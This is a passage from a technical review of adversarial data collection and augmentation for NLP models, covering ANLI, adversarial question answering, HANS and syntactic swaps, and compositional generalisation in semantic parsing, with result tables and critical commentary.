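The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round but only about half in the next two. A better model makes this problem worse. Suppose writers give the wrong label to a share e of their examples, and the model errs on a share m of the correctly labelled ones. If the model always disagrees with a wrong label, the share of wrong labels among its apparent errors is

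e / (e + (1 − e) · m)

If writers mislabel 5% of their examples and the model gets 20% of the rest wrong, about 21% of the model's apparent errors are really the writers' mistakes. If the model's error rate falls to 5%, that share rises to 51%. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training than unconfirmed ones, especially in the later rounds.

The training sets also include hypotheses that failed to fool the model, while the test sets contain only those confirmed to have fooled it. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. Random guessing would score about 33% on the ANLI tests.

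| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| With all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

The first score is zero by design, because the test consists of pairs that this BERT model got wrong. Each round of data added about 4 points or less on the tests from later rounds. Rounds 1 and 2 together raised accuracy on the round 3 test only to the level of guessing, partly because the writers in round 3 were trying to fool models already trained on the first two rounds.

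To control for the amount of training data, Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with ordinary pairs replaced by the same number of ANLI pairs. This raised accuracy on the three ANLI rounds by 15 to 28 points and changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by half a point or less.

Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points, but changed it by less than a point on negation, word overlap and spelling errors. This seems to reflect what ANLI covers, because over 30% of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed from each of the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities.

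The writers also left cues in their hypotheses. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second test and 44.4% on the third, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of how hard the tests are. But much of RoBERTa's gain on them may come from the way writers phrase hypotheses rather than from better inference.

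### Randomly assigned question writers

ANLI also differs from SNLI and MNLI in its passages, writers and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking writers to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed these differences by assigning writers at random in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar pretrained model), and a third wrote questions without seeing a model.

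All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage, marked the answers in the text and earned $0.75 for each set of five. Writers who tried to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, meaning its answer had an F1 overlap of less than 40% with theirs. The study used 741 question writers and cost about $50,000.

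Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all on the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, one a random sample of questions from the writers who were trying to fool it, and one ordinary questions. For each passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, they counted the fooling questions and drew that number from each source.

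They trained models on each set ten times, both alone and together with 23,100 existing questions. They evaluated the models on three adversarial tests from an earlier project and 12 reading-comprehension datasets from other sources. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match score, the percentage of answers that match the correct one exactly, averaged over each group of tests.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
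|---|---|---|
| Fooling | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Existing | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Existing and fooling | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Existing and random sample | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing and ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |

When trained only on questions written to fool a model, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on the adversarial tests than when trained on ordinary questions, but about 6 points lower on the other datasets. Adding the fooling questions to the existing questions as augmentation lowered the average on the 12 datasets by more than 4 points, while adding ordinary questions raised it by about 1.

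The random sample avoided most of this damage and kept all of the gain on the adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Developers who collect such data should therefore also keep the questions the model answered correctly.

The results varied by dataset. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT and RoBERTa after training on fooling or ordinary questions alone.

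| Test | BERT, fooling | BERT, ordinary | RoBERTa, fooling | RoBERTa, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 22.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 6.1 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| RACE (school exams) | 15.1 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| DROP (arithmetic over text) | 11.5 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 24.4 |

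DROP was the only one of the 12 datasets on which RoBERTa did better after training on questions written to fool a model than after training on ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had built DROP adversarially, and many of its questions involve numbers. In samples of 100 questions, Kaushik and colleagues found that 18 of those written to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones.

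Writers also stopped asking questions the model could already answer. In development sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those written to fool the model. Questions about dates are common in other datasets, so a model trained only on questions written to fool it gets too few examples of them.

The benefit also depended on the model. ELECTRA did no better on the adversarial tests when trained on questions written to fool it than when trained on ordinary ones. Training on questions written to fool BERT raised ELECTRA's score on one of these tests by about 3 points, but the gain was no longer significant when training also included the existing questions.

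### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether many rounds would work better. To make this feasible, they limited natural language inference to ten passages from old books and two labels, entailed and not entailed.

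Writers produced 11,000 hypotheses with each of three methods, in 20 daily rounds of 550. Some worked without a model, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and some tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was updated after each round. At least three other people checked every label.

A passage about the physicist Michael Faraday shows the difference in what people wrote. In the last round, a writer without a model stated the name of Faraday's mother. A writer trying to fool the updated model claimed that Faraday had at least nine aunts and uncles, and checking that claim requires counting his parents' siblings.

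For the test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages without using a model. Crowdworkers labelled 93.2% of them correctly. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, then levelled off. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% with data from the updated model and made 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. Data from the fixed model came in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

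Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different pretrained model, on each dataset. The table gives its accuracy on the expert test, along with some properties of the data. They made the datasets the same size before measuring the values in every row except the first and last.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the label check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
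| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and revealed the label less often. ALBERT gained 2.7 points, or 16% fewer errors, which suggests that the writers had found difficulties it shares with RoBERTa, the model they were trying to fool. But ALBERT's gain was smaller than RoBERTa's.

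### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues' expert test covers the same ten passages as the training data, while Kaushik and colleagues' 12 datasets come from other sources. Wallace and colleagues' three final models scored about the same as the starting model on HANS and on MNLI pairs from unfamiliar genres. So even 20 rounds of adversarial data brought no clear benefit beyond the ten passages, but they also did no clear harm, perhaps because the starting model had already learned from over 900,000 ordinary pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

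The studies also differ in how thoroughly they covered each passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 checked hypotheses per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions. The first few ordinary questions about a passage still teach a model something. After several hundred, writers who aren't trying to fool a model mostly repeat themselves, while having to fool one pushes writers towards new ideas. This explanation fits Wallace and colleagues' study, where ordinary data did better at first.

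Updating the model seems to matter less than the number of rounds. Examples written to fool the fixed model also beat ordinary data in the end, and with ALBERT they accounted for 1.5 of the 2.7 points gained.

Wrong answers left in the data may also help explain why the random sample worked better. Kaushik and colleagues had people check only about a fifth of the questions, though they discarded all the work of writers who made many mistakes. Any remaining wrong answers would be concentrated among the questions that fooled the model, as in the calculation for ANLI.

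An established assistant is closer to Wallace and colleagues' setting than to Kaushik and colleagues', because its list of intents is fixed and its developer can collect hundreds of requests for each intent. Adversarial collection may therefore suit an established assistant better than a new one, which still lacks ordinary requests. This is only a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments used customer requests.

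### What a fooling example costs

Adversarial examples take longer to write and check than ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues estimate that each cost about twice as much. Kaushik and colleagues paid 30 cents for a question that fooled the model and 15 cents for an ordinary one, which is the same ratio.

Keeping only the questions that fool the model costs far more per question than keeping them all. About 13,600 of roughly 50,000 questions ended up in the BERT fooling set, so the writers' pay came to about 70 cents for each question kept. The cost also rises as models improve, because writers need more attempts to fool them. ANLI writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second.

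Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial data is still better value, because a small amount of it is more useful than a large amount of ordinary data. A comparison at equal cost would set their 20 adversarial rounds against 40 ordinary ones. They did not collect that many, but accuracy with ordinary data had already levelled off, so doubling the amount would probably not have closed the gap. Ordinary data is the better choice on a small budget, because four adversarial rounds cost as much as eight ordinary ones, and ordinary data was ahead even after four rounds of each.

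### Language models that write the hard examples

Generating questions automatically saves most of the money spent on paying writers. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a program that learns from questions people wrote to fool a model and produces many more. It picks passages and likely answers, writes questions, and then filters or relabels them. Adding these questions to the training data raised F1 by 3.7 points on an adversarial test and improved results on nine of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used. People fooled the model in 8.8% of their attempts, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. Machine-written adversarial data can therefore help beyond adversarial tests, at least when it builds on human examples.

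More recent methods do without the human writers. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, used Llama 4 Scout to attack a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. Their method has four steps:

1. A search program finds labelled SNLI pairs that resemble a given premise.
2. Llama sees these pairs and writes a new hypothesis for a chosen label.
3. The program keeps the hypothesis only if RoBERTa misclassifies it.
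4. Three other language models label the pair, and the program keeps it only if all three agree with the intended label.

This left 6,637 pairs from one search method and 5,991 from another, out of about 30,000 candidates for each. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent. GNLI is a set of about 685,000 machine-written pairs that do not target any model's weaknesses.

| Training | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
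|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| With GNLI | 89.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 |
| With VAULT, labels unchecked | 91.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| With VAULT, labels checked | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

These gains seem to extend well beyond SNLI, but the baselines are hard to believe. Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa scored 31.1% on ANLI after training on SNLI and MNLI, and 53.7% after training on ANLI itself, so a smaller model trained on SNLI alone should not reach 75% on the same test. The MNLI baseline looks too low. Joshi and He's RoBERTa reached 73.8% on MNLI without adversarial examples, more than VAULT achieved.

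The experiment also lacks the most useful control, an equal number of Llama's hypotheses that RoBERTa had classified correctly. The gain might therefore come from Llama's fluent writing or the judges' careful labels rather than from targeting errors. The labels evidently mattered, since SNLI accuracy was 91.0% with the 16,147 examples that passed one judge and 92.1% with the 6,438 that passed three.

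Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, added a way to choose among the errors. A program groups them into clusters, which might correspond to negation or numbers, and learns which clusters to train on. After each round of training it receives the reward

G = gain on hard examples − β_f · loss on ordinary examples − β_c · share of the budget used

where β_f and β_c set the weight of each penalty. The main results on SNLI, ANLI and MNLI are identical to VAULT's to two decimal places, even though the method is different, so they provide no independent support. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, RoBERTa-large reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier system in the comparison. Kazoom and colleagues give no score for the same RoBERTa without the added examples, so the contribution of the adversarial data is unclear.

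Generated data that doesn't target a model's known weaknesses does little to fix them. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, had Llama 2 write pairs in the style of MNLI and used them to train another copy of Llama 2. When that copy had previously been trained on little data, enough generated pairs improved its MNLI accuracy about as much as real pairs did. On HANS, results improved in some settings and worsened in others, and real pairs usually helped more or harmed less. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports a better outcome with systematic variations written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding them to SNLI made a small ELECTRA model more robust, including to kinds of variation it had not been trained on, without lowering its standard scores.

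Experiments with several kinds of attack generally find that training on some kinds gives limited protection against others. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), programs disguised spam messages to get them past a BERT filter. The researchers trained BERT on only two tricks, inserting extra characters and inserting invisible ones. It came within 2.3 points of a model trained on the full range of attacks when tested on other tricks from the same families, but did much worse on tricks that worked differently, such as some that change how the text is encoded. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also finds that robustness to one kind of attack often transfers poorly to others.

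## Subject and object swaps in sentence-pair inference

"The lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "The actor saw the lawyer". A model that relies on word overlap predicts that it does, because the two sentences contain the same words. A banking assistant with this weakness could mistake "move $100 from savings to checking" for "move $100 from checking to savings". This is a structural shift, since the words are all familiar and only their order changes the answer.

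Training on one kind of adversarial example usually gave limited protection against other kinds. But adding a few hundred examples of subject and object swaps in one construction also raised accuracy on several other constructions.

### The HANS challenge set

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test for three heuristics that a model could learn from MNLI. The table shows how often each gives the right and wrong answer in MNLI's training data.

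| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
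| Constituent | A premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. A model can learn little about word order even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation. Joshi and He found that counterfactual edits strengthened the overlap cue in SNLI.

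Zhang and Pavlick showed the effect of this imbalance by training Llama 2 on machine-written pairs they had selected so that full overlap always went with entailment. The model's accuracy on HANS pairs with misleading overlap fell towards zero.

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and the heuristics give the right answer in half of the templates. The nouns and verbs fit together in any order, so a model cannot reject a swapped sentence as absurd. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

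BERT scored 84% on MNLI and was almost always right on HANS pairs where the heuristics work. On pairs where the heuristics fail, it scored far below chance, with 0% on subject and object swaps. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, so the test is hard for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes.

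### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two explanations:

- **Representational inadequacy:** BERT's pretraining did not give it the necessary knowledge of grammar. Fine-tuning then has to teach each construction from scratch, which should take many examples and bring little benefit for other constructions.
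- **Missed connection:** BERT can tell subjects from objects, but MNLI hardly ever requires it to. A few examples of one construction should then be enough to show that the distinction matters, and other constructions should benefit too.

Either explanation could hold for some constructions and not for others. McCoy and colleagues already leaned towards a missed connection, because earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects. More recently, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that in four language models, some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reliably captured who did what to whom. This information only weakly influenced the models' representations of whole sentences, so a model can extract it without making much use of it.

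### Swapped pairs from MNLI sentences

Min and colleagues made their best training pairs automatically, in three steps:

1. A program used MNLI's grammatical parses to find sentences with a full noun phrase as subject and another as object. It skipped pronouns and the verbs "be" and "have".
2. It exchanged the two phrases and corrected the verb. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
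3. It used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labelled the pair neutral.

The third step makes some labels wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller almost certainly met the buyer. Some swapped sentences are also nonsense, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage".

Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI. The largest set is only about 0.3% of the size of MNLI's training data. They trained BERT 15 times with each set and compared the average results with those of 100 runs without the added pairs from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). A single run would be weak evidence, because models with almost the same MNLI score can differ widely on HANS.

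They also tried keeping the original MNLI premise, turning sentences into the passive, and shuffling the words of both sentences and giving the pair a random label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on pairs with misleading overlap, where BERT scored 28% without augmentation.

| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Swaps, with the original MNLI premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
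| Passives | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| A mixture of swaps and passives | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Shuffled words | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout, despite the wrong labels. Nearly all the benefit of swaps came with the first 405 pairs. Shuffling brought no reliable improvement, so BERT had to be trained on pairs in which word order decided the label, not just on disordered text.

### Gains on other constructions, and the cost

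The targeted pairs include subject and object swaps, on which accuracy rose from 19% to 100%. Average accuracy on the other targeted pairs still rose from 30% to 66%. The table shows the effect, in per cent, of 1,215 swaps on four other constructions.

| Construction | Misleading overlap, before | Misleading overlap, after | Correct overlap, before | Correct overlap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
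| Prepositional phrases | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clauses | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Conjunctions | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passives | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

With the added pairs, for example, BERT usually recognised that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not imply "The banker called the tourists". None of the training pairs were of this kind, so the transfer is good evidence for a missed connection.

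Training on the swaps lowered accuracy from 96% to 77% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, a drop that did not show up in the MNLI score. Every swapped pair is labelled non-entailment, so BERT may simply have become more likely to give that label to pairs with the same words. That cannot be the whole effect, because average accuracy over overlap pairs, both those where overlap gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one, rose from 62% to 75%. Average accuracy over all of HANS rose less, from 57% to 62%.

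Mixing swaps and passives was arguably the better choice. With 405 pairs, the mixture scored 64% where word overlap was misleading and still scored 92% where overlap correctly suggested entailment, with 65% on HANS overall. Half of the passive pairs are true entailments, which probably kept BERT from treating shared words as a sign of non-entailment.

### Grammar or word order

Min and colleagues conclude that the swaps led BERT to use abstract knowledge of syntax that it already had. They suggest that BERT lacked such knowledge of passives and that a few hundred examples could not supply it. Tripling the number of swaps from 405 to 1,215 lowered accuracy on misleading passives from 29% to 13%.

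A model would produce much the same pattern if it followed a simpler rule and accepted the hypothesis only when its words came in the same order as in the premise. Judging by the published examples, this rule gives the right answer for swaps, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions with misleading overlap. It fails on passives. It would wrongly accept the inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers", because the words keep their order. It would also reject valid inferences that change the order, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". After augmentation, BERT rejected 33% of the valid passive inferences and only 13% of the invalid ones, so it did worse than guessing.

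The same rule would explain why accuracy rose only from 5% to 23% on the subsequence pairs and from 13% to 18% on the constituent pairs, where the order never changes. But BERT did not follow the rule strictly, since it still accepted two thirds of the valid passives. Its accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on one type of subsequence pair that the rule gets wrong, such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary".

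On either reading, a small number of examples led BERT to use an ability it already had. The disagreement is over whether that ability was knowledge of grammar or sensitivity to word order.

BERT can learn the harder constructions when it is trained on them more directly. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from HANS's own templates to the training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. When they left out the valid passives but kept the invalid ones, BERT scored 0% on the valid ones, apparently because it had learned to reject every passive premise. A developer who adds a new construction should therefore include examples of it with each possible label.

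### Inoculation with a sample of the test

Adding pairs from the test's own templates resembles a method that Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. To help diagnose why a model fails a challenge set, they train it briefly on a small sample of that set, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original data.

| Outcome | Likely cause of the failure | Challenge sets |
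|---|---|---|
| Challenge score recovers, original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model cannot handle the difficulty | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Original score falls | The two datasets conflict, or one has cues the other lacks | Numerical reasoning, SQuAD with distracting sentences |

The models were older networks without BERT's pretraining. For one of them, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation. These two tests only append a phrase such as "and true is true" to the hypothesis, so they are much easier to learn than HANS.

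A recovered score also does not prove the model has learned the intended skill. A hundred examples closed the gap on numerical reasoning, but three simple rules can score above 80% on that test. For instance, 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Larger pretrained models can show the same trade-off. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), 100 to 300 altered examples improved RoBERTa on the altered test but lowered its scores on the original examples.

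Inoculation adds examples from the same source as the test. Min and colleagues made their swaps from ordinary MNLI sentences and covered one construction, so their results on relative clauses are better evidence of how well a model handles structures missing from the added examples.

### Newer models on HANS

Larger models still learn the heuristics when developers fine-tune them on MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% or more on MNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail. BERT averaged 15% on those pairs in Min and colleagues' study, so the newer models did better but were still below chance. Adding a training objective built from a written statement of the correct principle raised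 their scores on the HANS pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%.

*UNMASK* (2026) instead changes the training method to reduce the influence of cues that a program finds. This raised BERT's accuracy on misleading overlap from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by about a point. The standard deviation across three runs was 18.9 points, so the same procedure could produce a much better or worse model.

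Prompted models are not trained on MNLI's imbalanced data, and the strongest handle swaps well. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several without giving them examples. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of Min and colleagues. The last three columns cover only pairs where the heuristic fails.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
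|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| BERT, with 1,215 swaps | 84 | 73 | 23 | 18 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Gemini Pro, prompted | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report 82% for GPT-4o on the whole of HANS, compared with 91% on MNLI.

Examples in the prompt can help or harm. When Yuan and colleagues included three MNLI pairs, Llama 2 70B fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on pairs with misleading overlap. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples greatly improved Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS. These examples apparently came from HANS itself, so the prompt acted as a small inoculation by exposing the models to the kind of pairs they were tested on. The study also tested models without instruction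 training, which often need an example before they can do the task at all.

A harder test of who did what to whom uses nested clauses, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with questions about such sentences. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. With three or more clauses, the models did better when the events were plausible, which suggests that they relied partly on what dogs and cats usually do. Extended reasoning raised accuracy but did not remove these errors. Customers rarely nest more than one or two clauses, and at those depths plausibility made little difference.

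## New combinations of known parts in semantic parsing

A customer of the airline assistant might write "Cancel the flight that lands before my first meeting on Friday". To act on this, a semantic parser has to produce a nested expression such as

cancel(flight(lands_before = start(first(meeting(day = Friday)))))

The training data may contain every word of this request, along with simpler requests to cancel a flight, find one by its landing time or look up a meeting. If no training request combines these parts, the parser needs compositional generalisation, the ability to interpret new combinations of familiar parts. It also needs this ability to interpret requests nested more deeply than any training example.

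*Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as covariate shift with the added assumption that training and test data share the same parts and differ only in how they combine them. This makes augmentation promising, because a program with the parts and the rules can build the missing combinations and work out their labels. A grammar can add thousands of constructions, compared with the one added by the subject and object swaps in MNLI.

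### Four tests

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets, each divided so that the test needs combinations that the training set lacks.

| Dataset | Example | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | "A girl in a house sneezed" becomes sneeze(agent = girl(nmod.in = house)) | Familiar words in new roles, new structures, and phrases nested 3 to 12 deep instead of at most 2 |
| SCAN | "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP | New uses of "turn left", or longer action sequences |
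| GeoQuery | "what is the tallest mountain in america" becomes a database query | New query patterns, or longer queries |
| CFQ | "Did M1 acquire a company" becomes a database query | Combinations as different as possible from those in training, with similar parts |

People wrote GeoQuery's 880 questions, while programs generated the other three datasets. Scores are exact-match accuracy unless stated otherwise.

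### Meaning first, sentence second

Most augmentation starts from a sentence and then needs a label. Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, worked in the opposite direction:

1. They took a grammar that generates valid meaning representations, the formal expressions a parser should output. COGS came with one, and they wrote the others by hand.
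2. They gave each grammar rule a probability and sampled new expressions.
3. They trained a T5 model on the original data in reverse, from expression to sentence, and used it to write a sentence for each new expression.
4. They trained the parser, another T5 model, on the original and generated pairs.

Yao and Koller call the third step backtranslation, but it involves no second human language.

They compared three augmentation distributions. The first took its rule probabilities from the training data, the second took them from the test data, and the third gave every rule for a given symbol the same probability. The second serves as an upper bound because a developer would not normally have the test data. All three produced the same number of different expressions, which makes this a fair comparison of which expressions to add.

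### Why a missing rule stays missing

The probability of a rule that expands the symbol N into the string ζ is its share of all expansions of N:

P(N → ζ) = count(N → ζ) / Σ_γ count(N → γ)

One rule in the GeoQuery grammar turns River into "most River", meaning the river with the most of something. The parser needs this rule for "what is the length of the river that runs through the most states?" The training data for this test has queries about the state with the most cities, but none about the river with the most states.

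Suppose the training queries expand River 100 times: 60 times into a named river, 40 times into "all rivers" and never into "most River". Estimated from these counts, the last rule has probability 0/100 = 0. An expression's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities, so the program will never sample an expression that uses this rule. If the three rules for River are instead equally likely, each has probability 1/3, and the missing pattern soon appears in the samples.

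On this question, T5 attached "most" to the states, both without augmentation and with examples from the training distribution. With examples from the test distribution, it produced the correct query.

### Deep nesting in COGS

A rule that occurs in training can still be too rare to produce deep nesting. Suppose a grammar adds another prepositional phrase, as in "the cake on the table in the house", with probability r at each opportunity. The chance of at least d levels is then r^d. Yao and Koller drew at most 21,000 samples for COGS. In a sample of that size, the expected number with five or more levels is 0.2 when r = 0.1 and 656 when r = 0.5.

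The table gives T5's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Source of added examples | Nested prepositional phrases | Nested clauses | Phrases attached to the subject | All of COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 32.3 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| Training distribution | 51.2 | 43.5 | 89.4 | 92.9 |
| Equal probabilities | 87.8 | 50.7 | 92.9 | 95.9 |
| Test distribution | 96.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 99.3 |

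For prepositional phrases, equal probabilities closed nearly 90% of the gap between no augmentation and the upper bound. Much of this improvement is not visible in the overall score, because 18 of the 21 kinds of test in COGS only put familiar words into familiar structures.

Equal probabilities helped much less with nested clauses, such as "Emma said that Liam believed that the cat slept". Yao and Koller found that this grammar produced very few deeply nested clauses. They suspect this is because each further clause takes two rules, while a prepositional phrase takes one. If each rule has a probability of 1/2, a further clause has a probability of 1/4, and the expected number of samples with at least five levels is about 21, compared with 656 if each level took one rule. The test distribution spread its examples evenly over all depths. Since equal rule probabilities do not produce equal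 numbers of structures, a developer who wants deeply nested clauses may have to specify them explicitly.

### What the other tests add

The next table gives T5's accuracy in per cent on the other three datasets. The CFQ column averages three ways of dividing the data.

| Source of added examples | SCAN, "turn left" | SCAN, length | GeoQuery, new patterns | GeoQuery, length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
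| None | 61.2 | 4.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 79.1 |
| Training distribution | 92.9 | 8.1 | 74.1 | 56.1 | 81.2 |
| Equal probabilities | 92.9 | 60.5 | 79.3 | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| Test distribution | 92.9 | 60.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 | 81.7 |

The SCAN results are less impressive than they look because the added data for the length test contained every correct answer. The grammar allows only 9,228 action sequences, and Yao and Koller used all of them. The parser still had to match them to the right commands, but it never had to produce a sequence it had not seen. In COGS, by contrast, the examples sampled using equal probabilities contained only 0.2% of the test expressions.

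On CFQ, all three distributions gained between 2 and 3 points. The grammar limited the gain because CFQ's queries contain variables that several conditions share, and a context-free grammar, which expands each symbol without regard to its surroundings, cannot keep them consistent. Many sampled queries were therefore nonsense. When Yao and Koller instead generated sentences for real queries from the development set, which has the same distribution as the test set, average accuracy rose to 88.6%.

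The generated sentences were often wrong too. For COGS's new structures, the reverse model reproduced the reference sentence only 30.9% of the time. Given the expression for "A teacher on the table called Emma", it wrote "A teacher called the table to Emma", a structure from its training data. A model trained on ordinary sentences has trouble generating unusual ones for much the same reason that the parser has trouble parsing them. Augmentation still worked, perhaps because many errors are partial. For one expression with eleven nested phrases, the model omitted only "in the bottle", so the pair of sentence and expression could still teach the parser to produce deeply nested output.

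Because the generated examples are noisy, it matters how the developer uses them. Mixing examples generated with equal probabilities into the original data lowered accuracy from 79% to 57% on CFQ, and from 74% to 22% on GeoQuery's new patterns. Training on the generated examples first and the original data afterwards avoided these drops. On SCAN's length test, however, mixing reached 60.5%, compared with 15.9% for training in two stages. Yao and Koller report the better procedure for each dataset, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

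### Five thousand varied examples or a million random ones

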